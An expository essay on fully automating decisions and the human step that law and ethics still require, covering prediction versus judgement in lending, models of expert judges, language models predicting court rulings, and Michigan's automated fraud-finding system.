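# Full automation of decisions and the human step that law and ethics still require

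## The parts of a decision and where a machine can take over

A decision is fully automated when a machine's output takes effect without any person having to approve it, as when software rejects a loan application and sends the letter. This is possible wherever computers sort cases that people used to decide, such as job applications, welfare claims, parole, medical treatment and the use of weapons. In many of these fields, a person is still involved although the machine could finish the job alone. Sometimes this is because the machine makes too many mistakes, and sometimes the machine does well enough but a law or a moral conviction requires a person. An outside observer may not be able to tell which reason applies.

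### Five parts of a loan decision

*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) divides all human activities into five components: data, prediction, judgement, action and outcomes. Its example is a visit to the doctor. X-rays and blood tests provide the data, the diagnosis yields a prediction of what each treatment would do, and the doctor and patient weigh the risks before treatment begins.

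A loan decision has the same parts. When a baker asks a bank for $10,000 to replace an oven, the data are her accounts and her record of repaying earlier debts. The prediction is the bank's estimate, based on those data, of the chance that she will default, say 10 per cent. The judgement is whether that risk is worth taking. The action is to refuse the loan or to approve it for a given amount and interest rate. If the bank approves the loan, the outcome is whether she repays it. If the bank refuses, she keeps using the old oven and the bank never learns whether she would have repaid.

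Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, give the two middle terms exact meanings. Prediction is using information one has to produce information one lacks. Judgement is working out how good or bad each action would be in each state of the world, and people have to supply it where nobody can write those payoffs down in advance as code. Their model has a safe action worth *S* and a risky action worth *R* if things go well and *r* if they go badly, with *R* > *S* > *r*. For the bank, refusing is safe and lending is risky. If *p* is the probability that the baker repays, lending is the better choice when

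*pR* + (1 − *p*)*r* > *S*.

Suppose that the bank gains and loses nothing by refusing a loan, earns $1,000 if a loan is repaid and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. If the probability of repayment, *p*, is 0.9, lending is worth 900 − 600 = $300 on average, and the bank should lend. Now suppose someone at the bank thinks a default would cost $10,000, because the branch would have to chase a well-liked neighbour for money and the town would hear of it. Lending is then worth 900 − 1,000 = −$100 on average, so the bank should refuse, even though the predicted chance of default is still 10 per cent.

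Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction complements the ability to spot hidden costs and substitutes for the ability to spot hidden opportunities. In their model, a hidden opportunity raises *R* and a hidden cost lowers it. A bank with no forecast takes the safe option and refuses the loan, so only good news about the baker could change its decision. A bank with a reliable and favourable forecast will lend unless someone spots bad news, such as a landlord about to end her lease.

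The border between prediction and judgement also moves, as Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb conceded in a 2016 article. Engineers made progress on self-driving cars by treating driving as a problem of predicting what a human driver would do. A reader commenting under the article pointed out that this kind of prediction can take the person's place, whereas someone must still judge how to act on a prediction about the world.

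### Four ways to handle the same application

A machine can therefore enter the baker's case at several points.

| Arrangement | What the machine produces | What is left for the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of default | A 10 per cent chance of default | Weighing the risk and deciding |
| Predicted judgement | An estimate that the officer would refuse | The decision, which the machine has only forecast |
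| Recommendation | A proposal to refuse | Approval, without which nothing happens |
| Full automation | A refusal, sent to the baker | Nothing |

A single bank can have both default prediction and predicted judgement. At a large US commercial lender, a scorecard (a statistical formula) turns a business borrower's details into a risk rating from 1 to 15. A manager then reads the file, including qualitative information such as how the firm's management behaved in a downturn, and sets the final rating, which informs the decision to lend. In *Managers versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) trained models on 37,449 of these ratings from 2010 to 2018 to predict the manager's rating. The best model matched it in just under 96 per cent of cases, compared with about 24 per cent for always guessing the most common rating.

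That baseline makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Of the loans the scorecard rated 9, managers left 7,671 unchanged and moved about 4,400 by one or two steps, so repeating the scorecard's rating would have matched the manager's for most of them. The model's agreement with the managers also doesn't show that the managers were right. Harding and Vasconcelos set defaults aside (the data contained only 359) and point out that a bank may have aims besides avoiding losses, such as helping minority-owned businesses. A model that copies managers' ratings therefore reproduces the combined effect of their aims, skill and habits.

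What a machine predicts is separate from how its output is used. Either a default forecast with a cut-off that somebody fixed beforehand or a forecast of what the officer would decide can produce a recommendation or an automatic refusal. Even a crude default score decides the baker's case if it is connected to the software that writes the letters, while an excellent copy of the officer's judgement has no effect on her if it stays in a file.

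One small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, has used three of the possible set-ups within a decade. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system then handled every application without human intervention until mid-2023. The lender then brought officers back. The system now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long, and an officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

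### In the loop and on the loop

People who design and regulate automated decision systems usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect. A human on the loop watches the running system and can intervene, but the system does not wait for approval of each decision. These terms are used loosely, though. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) treats both as ways of providing real-time oversight, and extends the loop over a system's whole life to include the people who define its requirements or train its models.

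In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the spatial image with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person's role is constitutive. If a decision is made anyway but the person could have stopped or changed it, the role is corrective. Baum and Laux compare the person to a gate in the first case and a switch in the second.

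Approving a decision and being able to veto it may look almost the same on an officer's screen. Under an approval rule, the baker's refusal waits in a queue until the officer confirms it, while under a veto rule it goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. If the officer is off sick that afternoon, the baker hears nothing under the approval rule but gets her refusal under the veto rule. Baum and Laux count the move from approval to veto as a change in kind, whereas a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 puts the two at neighbouring levels, as if the veto were only slightly more automatic.

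The test has an awkward result, which they accept. An officer who confirms every refusal without reading it is still in the loop, because the bank sends nothing until he clicks, even if he has only what economists call formal authority and the machine has the real authority. Being in the loop doesn't ensure that he thinks about the decision. An alert officer with a veto may protect the baker better, though no application waits for his approval. When he reads a refusal and lets it pass, he has no causal effect on that letter, but he would have stopped a bad one.

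In the corrective role, a person's timing determines which decisions they can affect. The officer who can veto a refusal as it happens can save the baker's application. An auditor who reviews last month's refusals and adjusts the cut-off helps only later applicants. A manager can also set limits in advance, such as forbidding the software to refuse anyone who has been a customer for at least ten years, and so shape decisions on files he will never see. Baum and Laux call these three modes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory. They expect the anticipatory mode to remain workable where a system acts too fast for anyone to follow it live.

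Human involvement can also differ between approvals and refusals. A bank could require an officer's signature on every loan approval but issue refusals automatically. No officer would then be involved in the refusals, which give applicants the most reason to complain.

One person can hold both roles, signing off each loan while also watching for signs that the machine is going wrong. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem because someone who works inside a process loses some of the distance needed to criticize it. They suggest adding an independent reviewer higher up who looks at patterns across many cases. An officer can lose that distance in a switch as well as in a gate. After years of reading the scores, he may come to see risk much as the model does, which makes his second opinion less independent.

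### Three reasons for keeping a person

A bank may keep its loan officer because the machine is not good enough on its own, because the law requires a person, or because the bank or the public it answers to thinks it wrong for a machine to decide on loans, however well it does so.

The Zhejiang lender brought officers back to improve performance, and Chen and colleagues mention no rule that required an officer. Regulators had capped the lender's interest rate at 24 per cent, so the AI system could no longer offset high risks with high rates, and competition was pushing the company towards borrowers whose useful information was not in any database. Loans from 2024 earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan, against an estimated 12,109 had the company followed the AI's advice. However, the officers lowered the value of about 43 per cent of the loans, and the difference in profit came mainly from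 the size of the loans. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms.

Members of the public also seem to distinguish between whether a machine can do a job well and whether it should. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about occupations drawn from a list of 940. Respondents rated each job twice, once for present AI and once for an imagined AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30 to 58 per cent of occupations. Opposition to automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change. Respondents also had moral objections to automating the work of fraud examiners, which is fairly similar to a loan officer's, even if machines could do it well. Answers about imagined machines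 cannot show that the moral objections are sound, but they suggest that better technology will not remove all of them.

Law is a separate reason for requiring a human step because it binds the bank whatever the bank believes about accuracy or ethics. Legislators may have written a rule out of concern for either, but the rule stays in force even if the concern about accuracy fades.

The residual human step is human involvement that the operator would drop on grounds of cost and accuracy but keeps because law or ethics requires it. It may be a gate or a switch. A bank's officer is a residual step if the bank would remove him as soon as law and ethics allowed. The Zhejiang company was free to remove its officers and did, but it later chose to have officers again, so they are not a residual step.

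A human step can become residual without anybody noticing. Suppose the law requires an officer to sign each decision, and the officer also catches the machine's errors. The machine then improves until he introduces as many mistakes as he removes. His job looks the same, but improving accuracy is no longer a reason to keep him in it.

In some kinds of lending, accuracy is no longer a reason to prefer a human decision. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2 per cent higher profits and 6.8 per cent lower default rates than human underwriting. Jansen and colleagues were already presenting the experiment in July 2021, as a comparison of human underwriting with "full automation", so the software is at least five years old. People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk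 loans, but people did worse on the risky and complex ones, where a defender of human judgement would probably most want an officer. The Zhejiang officers may have done better because they could see the machine's advice and question the applicant.

Each such improvement weakens the argument that an officer is needed to catch errors, but not the legal and moral arguments for having one. Harding and Vasconcelos thought their bank might process loans faster and more cheaply without its managers, with very similar results. If a bank in that position still has a person sign each refusal, it does so for reasons other than accuracy.

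## How a machine learns to predict a human judgement

The model that matched bank managers' ratings in almost 96 per cent of cases learned from ratings that managers had given before. Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, had a similar idea in 1923. He suggested that a linear model, which is a weighted sum of facts, could show "what is on the corn judge's mind", as the psychologist Robyn Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

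A bank that wants a model of its loan officer starts with a table of the applications he has already decided, one to a row. Most columns hold the facts he had, such as yearly sales, existing debts and missed payments. The last column holds his decision, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Programmers call these entries labels because they are the answers the model has to reproduce. The software looks for the weights that bring the weighted sum of the facts as close as possible to the labels across all the rows. When the baker applies for her $10,000, the software applies the same weights to her facts, and the total is an estimate of what the officer would do.

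The last column records the officer's decisions, not whether anyone repaid a loan. If the bank fills it with repayments instead, the same software estimates the chance of repayment. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes calls a model fitted to outcomes actuarial and a model fitted to a judge's predictions a bootstrapping model. Suppose the officer refuses every florist because a florist once cheated him. The better a bootstrapping model fits his record, the more reliably it will predict that he would refuse the next florist, whether or not that florist deserves a loan.

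### Why a copy can beat the original

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested how such copies perform on a set of judgements for which the right answers were known. The psychologist Paul Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to assess 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. The clinicians used each patient's 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire, to place the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis, which was psychosis for about half and neurosis for the rest.

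For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear model with the 11 scores as the facts and that clinician's ratings as the labels. He then compared the clinician's ratings and the model's predictions with the diagnoses. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the average clinician scored 0.28 and the average model 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinician they were based on. To check that the models had not just picked up quirks of the patients used to build them, Goldberg rebuilt them from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the other nine-tenths. The models were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

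His explanation is that people are inconsistent. A clinician will rate the same scores differently from one day to the next because of tiredness, boredom or illness, and this random variation can only make the ratings less accurate. The model applies the clinician's usual weights in the same way to every patient.

An equation known as the lens model shows how much consistency is worth. It uses four correlations.

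| Symbol | What it measures | Goldberg's average clinician |
|---|---|---|
| *Re* | How well a weighted sum of the facts predicts the true outcome | 0.46 |
| *Rs* | How well a weighted sum of the facts predicts the judge's ratings | 0.77 |
| *G* | How closely those two weighted sums agree | 0.68 |
| *C* | How closely the parts that the two sums leave out agree | 0.08 |

The accuracy of the judge is

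*G* × *Rs* × *Re* + *C* × √(1 − *Rs*²) × √(1 − *Re*²),

and the accuracy of the linear model of the judge is *G* × *Re*.

If the parts that the two sums leave out are unrelated, *C* is 0 and the judge's accuracy is *G* × *Rs* × *Re*. This is the model's accuracy, *G* × *Re*, multiplied by *Rs*, which is never more than 1. For example, a loan officer with *G* = 0.95, *Rs* = 0.7 and *Re* = 0.8 weighs the facts almost as well as anyone could, but inconsistently. His accuracy is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.53, while his model's is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

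This result depends heavily on the assumption about *C*. *Rs* may be low because the officer is erratic, but it may also be low because he notices things that a weighted sum cannot express, such as the fact that a large debt is harmless in a firm with a large confirmed order. In that case, his departures from the formula follow real differences between borrowers, and *C* is above 0. In this example, *C* would have to reach about 0.53 for him to be as accurate as his model. Goldberg's clinicians were far below that. On his averages, departing from their own formula reduced their accuracy by about 0.07, and the skill in those departures restored about 0.05, so the model was slightly more accurate.

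Averaging several people's judgements also removes inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged all 29 ratings for each patient, the average scored 0.35, while a model of that average scored 0.33. A bank whose committee pools many independent opinions would therefore gain little accuracy from a model that copied its judgements, though the model would be far cheaper than having every member read every file.

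Copying even the best clinician was a modest aim, because a simple formula reached 0.44 and the best clinician only 0.39. The formula, which Goldberg had derived from diagnoses in earlier work, added three of the questionnaire scores and subtracted two others. Goldberg recommended modelling the judge only where nobody reliably learns the outcome. Where outcomes are available, it makes more sense to predict them directly.

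### What the expert contributes

Dawes and Corrigan tested whether a model of a judge predicts better than the judge because it captures the judge's expertise. They compared such models with others whose weights they drew at random, fixing only the direction of each weight so that, for example, a better exam score always counted in a student's favour. They built 10,000 of these random models for each of five studies, and then tried giving every fact the same weight. They measured accuracy by the correlation between the predictions and the true outcome.

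| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

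The models of judges beat the judges in every row, but the random models did about as well and equal weights did better still, so the judges' particular weights added little accuracy. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. He cites a study of doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features the same doctors had recorded did.

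Dawes knew of one published exception, in which loan officers predicted better than models of their own judgements. In 1976 Libby asked 43 officers to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios that the officers had requested. They classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly on average, against 72 per cent for their models. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after rescaling some very lopsided ratios, and 72 per cent of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly. The dispute suggests that whether an officer or his model predicts better can depend on how somebody prepares the data.

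In all these comparisons, the people and the models worked from the same numbers. Dawes found no study in which clinical judgement beat a statistical formula when both used the same codable facts. The results are much weaker evidence about how a model would compare with an officer who can telephone the baker and ask why her sales fell in March.

### Predicting what a court will decide

Court cases consist mostly of text, and the rulings serve as the labels a program learns to predict. In 2016 Aletras and colleagues published an early attempt to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find that a state had violated someone's rights. Medvedeva and colleagues later objected that the inputs in this kind of work came from finished judgments. A court writes its account of the facts after hearing both sides, and may emphasize whatever supports its ruling. A program trained on these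 accounts may be detecting signs of a decision already made, which would not help an applicant who wants a forecast before going to court.

Recent work with much stronger software still has this problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to produce text), the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the same court. They concede that these were the facts "as the Court sees them after hearing both parties". They also gave the model the list of precedents the court had cited in its reasoning, which is another part of the finished judgment.

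Even with this help, GPT-5.4 hardly did better than a rule of always answering "violation", which would have been right in 17 of the 22 cases evaluated (77 per cent), those in which the court had found one. The model was right in 18 cases with minimal instructions and in 17 with detailed instructions on how to analyse such a case. Three senior law students nevertheless rated the reasoning produced under an expert's instructions as more comprehensive, at 4.45 out of 5 against 3.95. Twenty-two cases are too few to rank the instructions by accuracy, but the result is a reason not to treat a correct forecast as a sign of good legal reasoning, or good reasoning as a sign of a correct forecast.

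Raina and colleagues chose cases published from April 2025 onwards because they had found that models memorise well-known ones. A model trained on text about a ruling can repeat it without predicting anything. The precaution was incomplete because GPT-5.4's training data ran to the end of August 2025.

### Language models and judges on the same case

Some experimenters give judges and models the same invented or adapted case instead of using finished judgments. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated on GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial. The experimenters varied whether the description of the defendant invited sympathy and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, which gave four versions.

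Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment resembled the model. The sample of judges was small, with 31 spread across four versions.

Posner and Saran (2025) told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, and also asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Neither prompt made it behave like the judges, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited. The summary also describes this tendency as embedded in GPT-4o's architecture, but a handful of failed prompts cannot establish that.

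In a larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced legal rules against fairness in the particular case. When the models were told to follow the law, fairness had almost no effect on their answers, and when they were told to do justice, the rules had almost no effect. Asking the models to predict what judges would decide, instead of deciding themselves, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

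In an April 2026 lecture, which University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises, Posner suggested that the gap arises because language models learn the "official story" of the law. Their training text contains the reasons that judges write down, and judges moved by sympathy seldom say so in writing. Goldberg fitted his models to clinicians' actual ratings, so his method did not depend on what they said about themselves. If Posner is right, a model fitted to judges' votes, using facts that include the defendant's circumstances, might reproduce the effect of sympathy better than one trained mainly on their opinions.

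The lecture described another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules identically and without mistakes. However, if every departure from a rule counts as a mistake, some of those mistakes will be deliberate choices by judges, which a model that predicts judges well would also have to predict.

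*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those of 123 retired judges. Nobody knows the correct sentence in an invented case, so the study used the judges' average as the benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The paper argues that the models are therefore closer to any plausible correct answer.

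A machine that predicts the judges' average decision is not necessarily more accurate than the judges if they share an error. Suppose three judges give the same man 6, 8 and 10 years, and the right sentence is 4. A machine that answers 8 matches their average but is four years out, the same as the judges' average error and two years more than the error of the judge who said 6. Like Goldberg's composite clinician, the machine removes the variation between individuals but keeps the error they have in common.

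Consistency also depends on which model someone chooses and how they word the question. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five systems advised on whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other party could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 per cent of cases. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts shifted with small changes in the format of the question and often differed from human ones. If the law allowed a court to rely on such a model, the court would get uniform answers only by using the same model and wording every time.

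### When overrides become training data

In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) separated prediction from judgement and assumed that only a person could work out how good or bad each result would be. A few months later, Agrawal and colleagues described how a machine might learn to predict that judgement. When a person steps in because of a hidden cost, the intervention becomes data. After enough interventions, the machine may be able to infer when such costs arise, and it will recommend the risky action less often in similar cases.

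Suppose a bank's software recommends lending to a café, and the loan officer refuses because the council is about to dig up the street. The software learns very little from the first such override. After fifty, if the addresses and the dates of the roadworks are on file, it can predict that the officer would refuse, and it recommends a refusal itself, so he has nothing to override. It can do this without any account of why roadworks are bad for cafés or how much a failed café matters to the town, because it only has to predict when the officer would object.

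A firm could bring this about on purpose. Agrawal and colleagues suggest showing people predictions more often, so that they consider alternatives, and sometimes withholding the prediction. Without a prediction, a loan officer's cautious default is to refuse, so when the officer lends anyway, the firm learns that the officer saw an opportunity good enough to justify the loan.

Whether or not all judgement can be computed in principle, this kind of learning has practical limits. One that the economists mention is that some events are rare. Presidential elections come every four years, so even a complete record of expert judgements about them would be short. A bank may see one serious flood in a generation, and its officers will make too few decisions during it to teach a model what they would do in the next one, although their judgement may matter most then.

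Missing information is a more common obstacle. Some people refuse to give their data to a machine, and much of what an officer learns never reaches a database. Suppose an officer refuses a loan because the applicant contradicted himself on the telephone, but records only the refusal. The file may then look like an approved applicant's but have a different label. The model treats the difference as noise, just as it would if the officer had been tired. In the lens model, *C* is above 0 in this case, and the bank cannot measure *C* without outcomes to compare with the officer's decisions. Better records would help, because the model could learn more of the officers' judgement if the bank made them type up every conversation.

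The officers might not cooperate. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a machine needs a willing human trainer to learn judgement, and that workers have a reason to sabotage the training if its purpose is to replace them. An officer could give vague reasons or override recommendations he agrees with. They argue from incentives and give no data on how often this happens. The argument is weaker where an employer can train a model on decisions that people made years before anyone thought of replacing them.

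A model can also learn the judges' mistakes. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a model of them will use the same poor strategy. Fitting the model to several judges at once dilutes a prejudice that only one of them holds, such as one officer's distrust of florists. But if the whole branch distrusts florists, the model will apply that prejudice to every florist, without the lapses that occasionally lead an officer to approve one.

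Outcomes could expose such a mistake, but a bank sees them only for the loans it makes. If it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, it will not learn whether the other 400 would have repaid. Dawes's Oregon data had the same gap. Professors rated 111 graduate students, all of whom the department had admitted, so no one could say how the rejected applicants would have done. The comparison with the admissions committee's own judgements covered only 23 students. Dawes adds that selectors may take a student's success as proof that they chose well, when it is partly due to the training the student received after admission.

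The officer's decision is on file for all 1,000 applicants, so it is easy to measure how well a model predicts his judgement. But for the 400 he refused, the bank has no repayment records to show whether he was right. Repayments will eventually show whether he was wise to approve a loan the software recommended refusing, but not whether he was right to refuse one it recommended approving. The software still learns from that refusal to turn down similar applicants, even though nobody can check whether it was correct. The bank could find out only by lending to some of the people it would normally turn away, and accepting the losses if the officer had been right about them.

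## What changes when the prediction triggers the action

Before software can act on a prediction, someone has to choose the score at which it acts. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a bank that must approve or refuse each card payment without knowing whether it is fraudulent. The bank has to decide how much each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose it puts refusing an honest payment at $20, because an embarrassed customer may switch to another card, and approving a fraudulent one at $180. If *q* is the probability of fraud, approving costs 180*q* on average and refusing costs 20(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 0.1, so the bank sets the software to refuse any payment with a score above 10 per cent.

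Nobody assesses each payment any more, but the bank still relies on the human judgement behind the $20 and the $180. Agrawal and colleagues describe automation as encoding judgement in a machine's behaviour. The software then applies the two figures even to cases that nobody considered when choosing them. For example, a traveller trying to pay a hospital abroad loses far more than $20 when the software declines her card.

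### The queue for exceptions

The bank can also send doubtful payments to a person. Suppose a reviewer costs $5 per payment and is always right. If a payment has a 1 per cent chance of being fraudulent, approving it without review costs $1.80 on average. If the chance is 90 per cent, refusing it without review costs $2 on average. Both are less than the $5 review, which is worth paying for only when the chance of fraud is between about 3 and 75 per cent. The software therefore approves payments below that range, refuses those above it and sends the rest to the reviewer.

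A decision made without human review costs the bank the most, $18 on average, when the score is 10 per cent. If a review cost more than $18, the bank would have no review queue. In general, an operator who cares only about cost will remove the reviewer when the expected gain from review is less than its cost. This calculation counts only gains to the operator, so the bank's $20 covers the business it may lose but not the traveller's trouble at the hospital.

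Agrawal and colleagues suggest that machines suit common situations and may also suit the rarest ones, although people often assume that the rarest should go to a human. In common situations, someone already knows the best action and can program it. In the rarest, nobody knows enough to do better than a default. People would then handle the cases in between, which a machine can recognise but for which nobody has yet worked out the best action.

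Whether this is a good way to treat rare cases depends on the default. In the economists' model, the default is a safe action with a known payoff. A public agency could choose a default that protects its budget but is disastrous for the person concerned.

### What a reviewer is worth

The 2018 model by Agrawal and colleagues compares a safe action with a risky one and can be used to put a value on a loan officer's review. The model has no numbers, so the values below are illustrative.

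| Symbol | Meaning for a bank | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Payoff from refusing the loan and using the money elsewhere | 6 |
| *R* | Usual payoff from lending to a good borrower | 10 |
| *r* | Payoff from lending to a bad borrower | 0 |
| *e* | Probability that the machine identifies the borrower as good or bad | 0.9 |
| *ρ* | Probability of a hidden cost or a hidden opportunity, each equally likely | 0.4 |
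| *Δ* | Amount by which a hidden cost lowers *R* or a hidden opportunity raises it | 5 |
| *λb* | Probability that the officer spots a hidden cost | 0.8 |
| *λg* | Probability that the officer spots a hidden opportunity | 0.8 |

Half of all borrowers are good. When the machine identifies the borrower, the bank lends to the good ones and refuses the bad ones. When it doesn't, the bank refuses, because lending blind would be worth only 5 on average. Without an officer, the expected payoff is

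*e*(½*R* + ½*S*) + (1 − *e*)*S* = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.80.

An officer can improve on this in two ways. When the machine reports a good borrower, there is a one-in-five chance of a hidden cost that reduces the value of the loan from 10 to 5. If the officer spots it, he refuses and the bank gets 6, a gain of 1. This adds

*e* × ½ × ½*ρ* × *λb* × (*S* − (*R* − *Δ*)) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.072.

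When the machine gives no forecast, the officer may spot a hidden opportunity that would make a good loan worth 15. Lending is then worth 7.5 on average, compared with 6 for refusing. This adds

(1 − *e*) × ½*ρ* × *λg* × (½(*R* + *Δ*) + ½*r* − *S*) = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.024.

The expected payoff with an officer is therefore 7.896. The officer changes the decision on fewer than 9 per cent of applications, and his review adds 0.096 per application. If one unit is $100, that is $9.60, so an officer who costs $40 an hour has to finish each file in about 14 minutes to cover his cost. If he takes longer, the bank will drop the review unless law or ethics requires it.

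With these numbers, a better machine makes the officer less valuable, as his review is worth 0.24 if the machine never gives a forecast and 0.08 if it always does. But if refusing a loan is worth 7 instead of 6, the value of his review rises from 0.08 to 0.16 as the machine improves. Agrawal and colleagues show that, for an officer equally good at spotting costs and opportunities, better prediction makes judgement more valuable only if *S* − *r* is more than twice *R* − *S*, which means the bank must stand to lose more than twice as much from a bad loan as it stands to gain from a good one.

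These figures assume that the officer is always right when he thinks he has spotted a hidden cost, though Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that real human judgement is biased. The bank gains 1 when he correctly refuses a loan with a hidden cost and loses 4 when he wrongly refuses an ordinary good loan. If he makes one such mistake for every three hidden costs he catches, the benefit of his review disappears. A later section covers experiments that test how often reviewers improve on a machine's output.

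The basic model also assumes that the machine's forecasts are never wrong, so the officer has no errors to catch. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of its favourable reports are about bad borrowers, and the officer catches half of these errors. This would save the bank 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.135 per application, which is more than the value of his review in the original example. An operator who has not measured the machine's error rate therefore can't tell whether removing the reviewer is worthwhile.

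In an extension of the model, Agrawal and colleagues allow for such errors and ask how a firm should design its machine. Under some conditions, a firm whose staff are better at spotting hidden costs should choose a machine that gives more forecasts but is less reliable, because the staff limit the damage. If the firm later removes the staff to save money, it may be left with a machine that made sense only with someone checking it.

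### Formal and real authority

Even if a bank keeps the reviewer, he might not review everything. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A busy manager who signs whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes has only formal authority. Agrawal and colleagues apply the idea to machines. They assume that a person gets worse at spotting hidden costs as he monitors more kinds of case, but that a machine's predictions don't get worse as it covers more kinds.

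Suppose the officer has one small and one large loan application. A hidden cost or opportunity changes the value of the small loan by 5 and the large one by 9, and the other numbers stay as before. If he reads both files, he spots only half of the hidden costs, and his review adds 0.069 to the small loan and 0.281 to the large one, a total of 0.350. If he reads only the large file, he spots 80 per cent of its hidden costs and adds 0.416. He therefore does better to let the machine decide the small application, although reading that file would have improved the decision on it.

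In the full model, the person leaves decisions below a certain cut-off to the machine. A better machine can raise the cut-off, but doesn't always. The cut-off also rises when cases with large hidden costs or opportunities become more common, because the person has more reason to concentrate on those cases. People may therefore leave more kinds of decision to machines as the world becomes more complicated, whereas other economists had expected complexity to favour human workers.

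This is rational for the bank, but the applicant's stakes may be different. A $10,000 loan may be too small to deserve the officer's attention even if the baker's business depends on it. Her file may still name the officer as the person who decided.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a $47 million computer system whose functions included finding people who had claimed benefits fraudulently and recovering the money. A state report described the system as designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

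The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five people whom the agency had accused. The software looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and their employers' reports. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud by default. It did the same if she chose certain answers, even if she also said she hadn't meant to give false information. It then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If she didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages. It charged the first plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, $7,095 for benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

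The court wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, and could not determine whether someone had intended to mislead. A discrepancy can be a reason to ask questions, but the agency treated a discrepancy and an unanswered form as proof of a lie.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to let the software only propose decisions and have an examiner review them. The firm also wanted the questionnaire to offer fewer answers that would clear a claimant, and it urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. The agency introduced a form whose answers suited automatic processing, but it didn't make an examiner's review compulsory.

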